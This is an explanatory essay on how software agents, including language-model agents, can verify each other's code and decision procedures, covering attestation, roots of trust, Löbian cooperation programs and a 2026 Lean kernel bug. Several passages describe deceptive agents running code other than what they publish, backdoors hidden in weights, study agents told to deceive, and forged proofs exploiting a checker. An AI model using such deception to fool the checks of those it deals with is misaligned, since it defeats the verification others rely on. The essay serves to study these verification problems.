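# Where trust bottoms out when AI agents verify each other's decision procedures

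## Why agents that verify each other need a starting assumption

A software agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by buying, booking, paying, or bargaining with other people's agents. When two agents deal with each other, each would like to know beforehand how the other will act. Because both are programs, each can in principle read the other's code, run it, or prove things about it, which people can't do with each other's minds. Whether this helps depends on how the agent doing the checking knows that it has the right code and that the other agent will act by running that code.

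Take a single exchange. Agent A holds a dataset that B's owner wants, and agent B holds computing credits that A's owner wants. They have to send at the same moment, no court will hear a complaint, and they will never deal again. Each can cooperate (send the real thing) or defect (send junk). In points, the outcomes are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
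| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Game theorists label the payoffs T for the temptation to cheat a cooperator (5), R for the reward of joint cooperation (3), P for the punishment of joint defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

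That argument assumes that B's action doesn't depend on A's. Suppose instead that B's decision procedure (whatever fixes an agent's action given its inputs) makes B cooperate if it establishes that A will cooperate, and defect otherwise. If A knows this, it gets 1 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, which removes the dilemma. But A may be only fairly sure that B runs this procedure. Suppose B runs it with probability q, and otherwise always defects while appearing to run it. Cooperating then gets A 3q on average, while defecting gets it 1 in either case, so A should cooperate when q is above one third.

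B's owner has some influence over q, so the one-third threshold is less lenient than it looks. An honest B gets 3 points and a successful impostor gets 5, so a fake is worth making whenever making it uses up less than 2 points. A has to assume that B's owner can work this out too.

### Which program, is it running, and what will it do?

A's confidence in B involves three questions that are easy to confuse. The identity question is which program B is supposed to be. The execution question is whether that program is the one actually running, both now and when the agreed action is due. The behaviour question is what that program will do.

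Suppose B sends A a link to a public code repository. A then knows exactly which program B claims to run, but not whether B runs it, because B's owner may have published one program and started another.

Or suppose A somehow confirms that the machine at the other end is running the published files, bit for bit. If B is a large language model, those files are mostly weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and A may have no idea what they will do with tomorrow's inputs. Marcellino, in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, raises this about the whole idea of agents that reason about each other's source code: the "source code" is likely to be a neural network, and proving things about one may take more computation than anybody has. (For such an agent the decision procedure also includes the prompt, the tools and the surrounding software, any of which can change its action while the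 weights stay the same.)

A may be able to answer the behaviour question without being able to answer the other two. For example, a short program might cooperate whenever it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes it possible to prove that this program cooperates with an exact copy of itself. A might hold a correct proof of this, but the proof doesn't show that B has any connection to the program.

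Of the three, the execution question gets the least attention in theoretical work, which usually just gives each program the other's true source code. Someone on the discussion forum LessWrong asked about it directly in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* The asker understood how one AI could send another its code, but wanted to know what further information would convince the recipient that the sender is running that code and, harder still, how a system could prove what it will run in the future.

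One respondent argues that what runs on a piece of hardware is an ordinary empirical fact, which an agent could learn as it learns other facts. It might attach a debugger to the other agent's processor, copy the memory, reconstruct the program from the copy and prove things about the program, though the respondent calls this a hard and unsolved problem. Another respondent suggests that the agents swap their code and current state, so that each can run the other in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and compare its predictions with what the other does in the world. This respondent acknowledges that a deceptive system could simulate an honest one and pass along the honest one's answers.

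A third proposal, for logs that the other side may audit at any time, brings out something that is easy to miss. Good enough logs could show that the agreed program is running. They could not show that nothing else is running next to it, and a second program that quietly overrules the first is all a cheat needs. To exclude that, A would have to know how much computing power B has. (The thread goes on to ideas for using up B's spare computing power, and for a successor agent that both sides build together.)

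### The regress

In all of these proposals, A learns about B through something other than B. If A attaches the debugger, it gets a copy of some memory, but B's owner may have tampered with the debugger or wired it to a second processor that runs the honest program only for inspection. A can test the debugger with another instrument, but then it has to ask whether that instrument is reliable. If the copy travels over a network, somebody may swap it on the way. If an inspector signs the copy to prevent that, A needs to know that the signing key is the inspector's and that nobody has stolen it. Evidence about B reaches A through a checker, a channel or a signer, and A can question each of these just as it questioned B.

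Putting the checker inside B's machine doesn't get around this. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener) describes the flaw in relying on antivirus programs alone: "software cannot effectively verify itself". Malware with the same privileges as the antivirus program can tamper with it.

The regress also occurs in factories. A device that signs reports about its own software needs a secret key, and a manufacturer that generates the key elsewhere has to get it into the device without leaking it. The manufacturer can encrypt the key for delivery, but that requires another key, which someone must already have delivered safely. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023 as RFC 9334, call these "recursive problems". Some amount of physical protection ends the recursion, ranging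 from a cheap option, a building with locked doors, to an expensive one, a guarded region of a chip that is the only place the key is ever unencrypted.

A chain of checks can go on forever, loop back to something it was supposed to establish, or stop. Working systems stop at a primitive assumption, which is a premise the system uses but cannot check.

### Roots of trust, and the cryptography above them

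When the stopping place is a component, engineers call it a root of trust. The most apt definition is in the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), an industry specification for the TPM, a security component that keeps and signs records of the software a computer has loaded. It states that roots of trust "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". NIST, the US standards institute, gives two definitions in its glossary entry *roots of trust*. The shorter is "A starting point that is implicitly trusted", and the longer describes highly reliable components that perform critical security functions. High reliability is desirable, but an unreliable component in the same position would still be a root of trust, and nobody would find out that it was unreliable.

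The TPM specification requires three such roots. The measurement root is the first code the processor executes after a reset, and it records the identity of what the machine loads. The storage root keeps those records where other software can't alter them, and the reporting root signs them for an outsider. If the measurement root records a false value, the other two will still store and sign it, and the outsider will receive a false report with a valid signature.

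The wider notion of a trusted computing base covers all the hardware and software whose failure would break a guarantee, which on most machines includes the operating system. A scheme may be able to catch failures in parts of the base. If someone replaces the operating system, an honest measuring root will record the replacement, but nothing in the scheme does the same for the measuring root itself.

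Above the root, verification relies mostly on three pieces of cryptography. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that anyone can compute from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, a changed file in practice gives a different one, and for a good hash function nobody knows a feasible way to find two files that share a string. A and B can therefore agree on which program they mean by exchanging a few dozen characters. In this field, a measurement is a hash of the code and settings that a machine has loaded.

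A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. The holder of the private key computes the signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key signed exactly this message. A signature can be valid even if the message is false or the private key is held by someone who shouldn't have it.

A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain person, company or device. The key that signed it may have its own certificate, signed by another key, forming a certificate chain. The chain ends when the checker reaches a key it already has on file, known as a trust anchor. Much depends on this last step. The Trusted Computing Group notes in its specification that the key identifying a TPM is no more trustworthy than one ordinary software could generate, unless a trusted party has certified it.

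The specification describes two ways for A to judge B's code with these tools. If A has only the code's hash, A must already know which hashes belong to good programs. If the code carries its author's signature, A can rely on the author instead of a list of hashes, but is then exposed to the author's mistakes. The specification therefore recommends recording both the hash and the signature where somebody may later need to revoke a faulty version.

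On a typical computer, the manufacturer vouches for the root, and according to the specification, the manufacturer's reputation is what allows anyone to trust it. The scheme uses hashes and keys, but it ultimately depends on an opinion about the manufacturer.

### Who does what when a machine reports on itself

An attestation is a signed statement of a machine's measurements, made for a distant party. RFC 9334 names each role in the process, which is useful because one company often plays several. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, which in the exchange above is the computer B runs on. The relying party, here agent A, acts on the outcome. The verifier compares the evidence with a policy and passes its result to the relying party. The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that machines of this kind produce accurate evidence.

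The regress appears when a relying party decides whether to trust a verifier. Normally it trusts the verifier because it already has the verifier's key. If it wants more assurance, Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the verifier first act as an attester and prove its own good state to the relying party. This could expose a verifier that malware has taken over, but the relying party now has to trust whoever endorsed the verifier's hardware. Birkholz and colleagues use "root of trust" for the components that an endorser must vouch for because no evidence about them exists.

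They also concede that a machine's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence. A verifier can insist on very recent evidence, but B still acts after it attests, so the evidence can't guarantee that B will be in the same state when it acts.

### Checking, and what people do when they can't check

Gligor and Wing (2011), in *Towards a Theory of Trust in Networks of Humans and Computers*, distinguish computational trust from behavioural trust. Computational trust exists among devices and networks and relies on cryptography and verification. Behavioural trust exists among people and organisations and depends on their preferences and their beliefs about each other.

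On this account, a receiver doesn't need to trust the sender, or know who sent a message or why, if it can verify every property of the message that could harm the receiver, using resources worth less than the message. It needs trust when checking fails. A property may be undecidable (no algorithm settles it in every case), or checking it may take more resources than the deal is worth. The receiver must then either decline the deal or rely on the sender.

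Gligor and Wing illustrate this with a one-shot game between two anonymous players who start with $10 each. The trustor may hand over the $10, which a dealer quadruples, leaving the trustee with $50. The trustee is supposed to send back half, so that both end with $25, but can keep everything. In the experiments that Gligor and Wing cite, 14 of 15 trustors handed over the money, although standard theory predicts that none would. Cheated trustors would also pay to punish the trustee, but they had almost no wish to when a random device had determined that the trustee would cheat. Gligor and Wing conclude that behavioural trust combines attitude to risk, a specific aversion to betrayal, and beliefs about how trustworthy the other party is.

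AI agents fit this division awkwardly. They are programs, so hashes and signatures apply to them, but their behavior may be as hard to verify as a person's. Betrayal aversion has been found in humans, and there is no particular reason to expect it in software. Incentives carry over more easily, at least through the agent's owner. If each agent posts a deposit worth more than 2 points and forfeits it by defecting, defection brings less than 3 points against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector. Cooperating is then better in both cases, so A can ignore B's code. The LessWrong thread describes a similar scheme in which governments bring spare hostages to a hostage exchange, and a commenter correctly points out that this changes the payoffs and verifies nothing. A's starting assumption is now that somebody will notice a defection and actually take the deposit.

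Gligor and Wing also warn that correct code is not enough for trustworthiness. A sender that meets its specification can still start in a bad state, have the wrong configuration, or pass on bad input from a human. The warning applies especially to AI agents, since an agent can have exactly the agreed weights but a different prompt, a case Gligor and Wing did not consider in 2011.

We examine eight cases: programs that prove facts about each other's source code, a proof checker that accepted a false result, attested hardware, the 2025 attacks that forged its attestations, cryptographic proofs of a model's output, checks on a machine that holds no secrets, inspection between parties who distrust each other's hardware, and public registries of agents' reputations. For each, we ask which of the identity, execution and behaviour questions it answers, and what somebody has to accept unchecked to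 rely on the answer.

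## Programs that cooperate after proving facts about each other's source code

If agents A and B each hold the other's true source code, the identity and execution questions are settled and only the behaviour question remains. Theoretical work on that question has produced short programs that cooperate with each other in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, even when they aren't copies of one another, and that no opponent can exploit.

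In the program version of the game, each owner submits a program instead of picking an action. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs C (cooperate) or D (defect). Moshe Tennenholtz, in the 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*, called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither owner could get more by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect are in program equilibrium, because an owner who replaces one of them still gets at most 1 point. Letting programs read each other's code also makes equilibria with better outcomes possible.

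The simplest example is a program known as CliqueBot:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == CliqueBot.source:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

A program can contain a description of its own text, by a standard trick called quining. Two copies of CliqueBot get 3 points each. If B's owner submits anything else, the texts no longer match, A's program defects, and B's owner gets at most 1. In episode 49 of the AXRP podcast (Filan 2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld says that several papers arrived at this program separately, starting in about 1984.

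Trivial differences can defeat a check for identical source code. Oesterheld mentions an extra space, or an owner who writes the same rule with its two branches in the opposite order. Two owners who have never spoken are unlikely to produce identical files, and they can't if one writes in Python and the other in C++. A's owner could add a list of approved programs, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that somebody then has to do all the relevant reasoning beforehand, outside the program. Looser checks on the text are worse, since a program that defects can satisfy them. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and the winner, as he remembers it, contained those words and defected.

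### FairBot and DUPOC

A sturdier program would respond to what the opponent does, however its owner happened to write it. Barasz and colleagues propose FairBot:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) == C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

PA is Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can both be encoded as numbers, which lets PA express, and often prove, statements about what a program will output. But FairBot puts no limit on the length of the proof, so a computer running it might search forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use a version that always stops, called DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

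```
def DUPOC_k(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent(DUPOC_k) == C"):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Here `proof_search` goes through every string of up to k characters and checks whether it is a valid proof of the statement in quotation marks.

DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, any opponent that DUPOC(k) cooperates with will also cooperate. DUPOC(k) therefore never gets 0 points while its opponent gets 5, regardless of the opponent or k. Against a program that always defects, a sound system has no such proof of any length, so DUPOC(k) defects and both get 1.

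When it plays against a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. This is hard to predict because each copy returns C only if it first finds a proof that the other returns C. Such a proof seems to require showing that the first copy proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues have asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two copies would do. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% expected the search to run out and both copies to defect.

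### The Löbian argument, line by line

Let p be the statement that DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k), and write □p for "p has a proof of at most k characters".

1. Suppose □p. The search covers every string of that length, so it finds the proof and the program returns C. That makes p true.
2. Step 1 relied only on the program's code, and the proof system can go through the same reasoning. It therefore proves the conditional □p → p: if p has a short enough proof, then p is true. It can prove this before anyone has settled whether p has a proof.
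3. Löb's theorem states that if a system proves □p → p, it also proves p. So a proof of p exists.
4. If that proof fits into k characters, both copies find it and both return C.

Step 3 is the surprising one. Löb's theorem shows that a consistent proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it's true" only for statements it can also prove outright, though one might expect it to do so for any statement.

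The theorem's own proof gets around the regress with a sentence that refers to itself. Leave lengths aside for a moment and let □ mean "has a proof of any length". A standard construction gives a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then p". The rest takes four steps:

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then the system proves "if Ψ has a proof, then p", since that is equivalent to Ψ. It also proves that Ψ has a proof, by checking the one it has. Together these give a proof of p. So □Ψ → □p.
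2. The system already has □p → p. Hence □Ψ → p.
3. But "□Ψ → p" is equivalent to Ψ, so the system has just proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ now has a proof, □Ψ holds, and step 2 yields p.

Critch and colleagues also define CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", which cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of CUPOD(k) nevertheless defect against each other when k is large, because a short enough proof that they defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem applies again.

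### How large k has to be

A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, so no proof fits within DUPOC(10)'s tiny budget, and it defects against everyone, including a program that always cooperates. Critch and colleagues illustrate the effect of budget size with CUPOD against a program that always defects. CUPOD(10) finds no proof of the defection and cooperates, while CUPOD(1,000,000,000), whose budget is about 200,000 pages of text, has ample room for the proof and defects.

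For two copies of DUPOC(k), a bigger budget also means a longer proof, because the statement they need to prove mentions k. But k appears in the proof only as a written number, and a billion takes just 30 binary digits. The proof therefore grows far more slowly than the budget and, past some threshold, fits inside it.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem with limits on proof length and uses it to show that such programs can cooperate. According to *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), the language model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking a list of open problems, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of the cooperation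 result for one fully specified proof system.

Nobody has calculated the threshold for such a system, and Levine lists the task as an open problem. A naive search would be hopeless in any case, because the number of strings to try grows exponentially with their length. But Critch and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't depend on the order of the search, so if both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. In practice, B could send A the proof along with its code, and A would only have to check it.

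### Partners written differently

The Löbian argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same source code. Barasz and colleagues apply it to two separately written FairBots. Let p₁ be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and p₂ the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From the code of the two programs, □p₁ → p₂ and □p₂ → p₁.
2. So if both statements have proofs, both are true.
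3. A proof of "p₁ and p₂" contains a proof of each. Hence □(p₁ and p₂) → (p₁ and p₂).
4. By Löb's theorem, p₁ and p₂.

The programs can be written in different languages and use different proof systems. They can still cooperate if arguments like this one work in some common system, each program's own system proves everything the common system does, and the common system can prove that the programs' systems do so. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two programs' systems may even contradict each other, as long as they share such a common system.

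Critch gives a condition for cooperation between programs that can search only for proofs of limited length. A program is G-fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, within a length limit of k plus an allowance G that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once their length limits are large enough, given some technical conditions on G and the proof system. The allowance matters because a proof needs more space just to describe a longer program.

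FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 points when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If the opponent itself searches for proofs, this second proof has to show that a search in PA finds nothing. PA can't prove that, because doing so would prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore looks for the second proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, an assumption FairBot doesn't need.

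### Rice's theorem and the honest partners that DUPOC refuses

Programs can demand a proof of cooperation because no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will cooperate with a given program A. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out such an algorithm for any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. "Cooperates with A" is such a property. For example, take an arbitrary program M and build an opponent that runs M to the end and then cooperates. The opponent cooperates exactly when M stops, so a perfect test for cooperation would also be a perfect test for whether programs stop, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

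DUPOC(k) gets around this by cooperating only when it finds a proof, within its budget, that its opponent will cooperate. It therefore never cooperates with a program that would defect, but it refuses honest partners whose cooperation has no proof within that budget. Critch and colleagues have in mind opponents made of "spaghetti code", which is too tangled to analyse efficiently. They see some good in these refusals, because owners in a population with many DUPOCs benefit from writing programs that are easy to verify, though an owner whose agent is honest but hard to analyse still loses out.

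If every program has to stop within a known time, Rice's theorem no longer prevents A from finding out what B will do, because A can run B's code. But B may be running A's code, which runs B's, and so on. Programs in the simulation-based branch of the field avoid this regress by cooperating without any simulation with a small probability ε. The chain of simulations then ends after about 1/ε levels on average. Levine reports that proponents find this approach more robust and less mind-bending than Löbian cooperation. However, such a program also cooperates with a pure defector with probability ε, so it lacks DUPOC's absolute protection.

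### Machine-checked outcomes, and one question that stays open

People, including experts, are bad at predicting what these programs will do. Critch and colleagues pose an exercise, marked "easy", about a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They answer that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large k, DIMCID defects against every opponent. If DIMCID found a proof of the conditional, it would defect. "I cooperate" would then be false, which makes the conditional true. So the conditional is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable, whatever the opponent does.

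This is a good reason to let a computer check the reasoning, and Duclaux and colleagues did so in Lean, a programming language whose small core program (the kernel) checks every step of a proof. Their development has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. It took two months, and language-model agents wrote most of it. About 96,000 of the lines prove one fact, that the proof system can verify its own proofs with a limited increase in length. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger version. A sceptical reader doesn't have to read the whole development. If the kernel and an existing library of mathematical logic are correct, the reader only needs to check the ten definitions that fix what the theorems mean.

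Duclaux and colleagues also determined the outcome of DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k), which Critch and colleagues had left as an open problem. The two programs are identical except that C and D are exchanged, so they should take opposite actions. Since DUPOC can't be exploited, that would leave only the outcome where DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues saw this argument but couldn't complete it, because they had no guarantee that the proof system treats C and D alike. Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system whose only axiom about the actions is that one of them is the number 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which. Exchanging C and D in any proof then gives another valid proof of the same length, so the argument holds for every k. With the payoffs used here, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0. The result is proved only for this proof system, and whether a less symmetrical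 one would give the same outcome remains open.

The formalization decides 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine all depend on one question about the length of proofs. For example, one program defects if it can prove that its opponent is literally CUPOD(k), and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC(k), its search for a proof fails, so it cooperates. But to prove that it cooperates, DUPOC(k) must show within k characters that a search through all proofs of k characters fails.

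Such a certificate can't always fit. Suppose a program searches for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it doesn't. A successful search would make the proved statement false, so in a sound system the search fails and the program defects. If a proof of that failure fitted within the same budget, it would provide the proof that the search was looking for, which is a contradiction. Nobody knows how much longer than k the certificates have to be. The nine undecided pairings depend on how many characters the system needs to prove that no contradiction has a proof of up to n characters. The known lower limit is some small power of n, but it is unknown whether about n characters are enough. For their experiments, Duclaux and colleagues assume that the certificates don't fit, and then repeat the analysis on the opposite assumption.

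### When programs see only part of each other

In the theory so far, each program sees its opponent's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that have less information. In their model, a program receives a belief, which is a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, a number that measures its caution.

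The researchers use a fixed library of eight programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, DUPOC, CUPOD, and four that simulate their opponent against simpler programs. Transparency t is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A belief can fail to distinguish programs either because they behave alike or because their code looks alike. The researchers calculate every equilibrium for 101 values of t and nine of α. They also simulate populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. The payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

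At full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in complete cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. Under the opposite assumption about proof length, 959 populations ended in complete cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped. With partial transparency, cooperation appears abruptly once t reaches a threshold. At α = 0.8, with beliefs that blur together programs that behave alike, every equilibrium is mutual defection at t = 0.47, but at t = 0.48 full cooperation is an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. At α = 0.5 the threshold falls to 0.14, or to 0.07 when beliefs instead blur together programs whose code looks alike. At α = 1, where programs require certainty, cooperation is possible only with full transparency.

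The 0.48 threshold comes from eight programs that the researchers selected, so it is not a fact about real agents. Under the opposite assumption about proof length, there is no single threshold. The trade-off behind it seems more general. A program that cooperates based on a belief can be wrong about its opponent, so the version of DUPOC that uses beliefs is no longer safe from exploitation. Partial transparency lets less suspicious programs cooperate with each other, but some of them will lose when their beliefs are wrong.

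### What language models do with each other's code

Theorists wrote all of these programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can read and write such code. In the reading test, models saw the source of 239 programs from a library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It was still right 84.2% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising labels like "tit for tat". Programs that used randomness were harder to predict. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

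Even so, 88% accuracy on the library's programs doesn't mean A has an 88% chance of being right about B. Nobody wrote those programs to fool a reader, but B's owner gains 2 points by fooling A and can test many drafts on a copy of the same model until one fools it. DUPOC doesn't have this weakness, because a sound proof system has no false positives for a cheat to find.

In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten successive matches of ten rounds each, and could read the opponent's previous program before writing their next one. Some were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote programs designed to mislead, but didn't do much better than their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs became simpler over time and approached tit for tat. After the first match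 they also largely stopped inspecting the opponent's code during play, and relied on the record of past behaviour instead. A and B, who meet once, have no such record. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't use formal verification, so their results don't show whether language models could make Löbian cooperation work.

### If the source shown is not the source that runs

If B's owner publishes DUPOC(k) but runs a program that always defects, A cooperates and gets 0.

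Suppose each owner can always swap a program for another that looks the same to the opponent and takes whatever action the owner prefers. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the program game then has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game (leaving aside owners who choose their program at random). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. An owner who can run something other than the published code can always make such a swap, however good A's proofs are, so A also needs an attestation or some other outside evidence.

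Testing B's behaviour has a similar weakness, because B can act differently on any input that A didn't try. Tests therefore deter cheating only if B can't tell them apart from the real exchange.

### If the program is a neural network

One reply to Marcellino's objection about neural networks is that the objection will probably no longer apply to superintelligent systems late in their development, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to rely on an agent today.

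The objection is slightly too strong. If A knows B's weights and every input B will receive, including the random numbers, A can run the network and see the output. The record of that calculation is a proof of what B will do, although a very long one, since a single step of a large model takes billions of operations. But A rarely knows all the inputs. B's prompt may contain private instructions, its tools may return anything, and its action may depend on a simulation of A. A then needs a proof that covers every input B might get, and running the network on each one is infeasible.

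Proofs that cover many inputs at once exist for tiny networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves minimum accuracies for small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers, using an understanding of how the networks work to avoid checking every input separately. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism. Small, unexplained irregularities in the weights added up and weakened the guarantees. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) does the same for networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. The method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks the researchers trained, in about a third of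 the time that checking every input would take.

In 2026, exact theory has still not moved beyond this scale. Levine poses the open problem of whether a certain kind of simplicity forces a network that does modular addition to use one particular, readable mechanism, and the suggested first case has nine hidden neurons. Duclaux and colleagues likewise say the main task is to bridge the gap between their toy programs and large networks, and they expect research into what networks compute internally to help. Even a guarantee of 95% accuracy would not help DUPOC, because it needs a guarantee about the exchange at hand, and a cheat (or a backdoor hidden in the weights) would make the failure occur in that exchange.

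A more promising solution is to have something simpler than the network choose the final action. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's set-up, the model writes a short program, and the program plays. B's owner could likewise let a language model negotiate and draft while a few dozen lines of code decide whether to release the computing credits. Those lines can be as easy to analyse as DUPOC. But the arrangement works only if nothing else on B's side can release or withhold the credits and the output C actually sends usable ones, and a proof about the short program establishes neither condition.

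Levine describes logical induction as another option when an agent can't find a proof. This method assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A could use it to estimate how likely B is to cooperate, but A would then again be one of the agents that act on a belief, so cheating would be possible.

### If the proof system is not sound

DUPOC is safe from exploitation only if its proof system proves nothing false. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that a pure defector will cooperate. A DUPOC with a large enough budget would then cooperate with the defector, which would score 5 points.

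A consistent proof system isn't enough either. If PA is consistent, then so is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". An opponent defined to cooperate only if PA contains a contradiction will defect, but a FairBot using the extended system proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperates in return, and gets 0. Barasz and colleagues mention that this system still allows cooperation with an ordinary FairBot, so a successful exchange with an honest partner wouldn't reveal the fault.

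A can't use PA to prove that PA is consistent, because of Löb's theorem. If PA could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", which amounts to proving its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem, with "0 = 1" as p, it would also prove that 0 = 1. The stronger system PA+1 proves that PA is consistent because it has that as an axiom, but then A has to trust PA+1.

PA itself is not much of a worry, because mathematicians have used it for over a century without finding a contradiction. But A runs software that is supposed to accept only valid proofs, and a bug in that software can let a false statement through even when every axiom is true.

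## The proof checker that accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 a bug of this kind was discovered in Lean, the language Duclaux and colleagues used to check their results about DUPOC. Until Lean's developers fixed the bug, anyone who knew about it could get Lean to accept a proof of any statement, true or false.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that someone, in practice a computer, has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person or a language model writes the proof in a fairly convenient language. A large program called the elaborator expands it into a fully explicit proof, which the much smaller kernel then checks. Bugs in the elaborator and dishonest users do no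 harm as long as the kernel rejects every invalid proof. But no later step would catch an invalid proof that the kernel accepted, so the kernel is a root of trust.

An agent that acts on proofs therefore has a kernel in its trusted computing base. For DUPOC, the kernel is the part of `proof_search` that decides whether a string is a valid proof. If B sends the proof along with its code, to save A the search, then B's owner chooses the file that A's kernel reads. A kernel that has correctly checked proofs written in good faith for years may still fail on a file designed to exploit it. One failure on any subject is enough, because B's owner can prove anything from a single contradiction.

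### From 25 to 28 July

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. It is nearly a century old, and extensive testing has never turned up a counterexample (Paulson, 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*).

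On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps that Lean could detect, and the kernel accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, the statement that Lean defines as having no proof, and reported the bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, writes that the team pushed a fix one hour after the report. The repaired version, which Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) documents, carries the same date. (The Lean FRO is the organisation that develops Lean.)

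The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its values. It is nested if its definition uses the type inside another type, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel omitted a check on part of such definitions. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean.

According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar cheekily used the bug in launching a company built around a rival checker he had co-written. He wasn't trying to pass off a false theorem, and the paper says anyone who reviewed the proof could see the cheat.

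The bug is no reason to doubt other theorems that Lean has checked. To trigger it, somebody had to write a program that passed a malformed definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's normal front end would have rejected the definition. Anyone can also run an older proof through the repaired kernel, which accepts all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns against concluding either that a proof with Lean code must be right or that the bug makes Lean's checks worthless.

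Some people suggested that Lean should restrict which programs can access the kernel directly. De Moura calls this misguided. An attacker can also write Lean's compiled proof files by hand or alter the computer's memory, bypassing the front end either way. Agent A has the same problem because it can't control how B's owner makes the file.

### One proof, two different bugs

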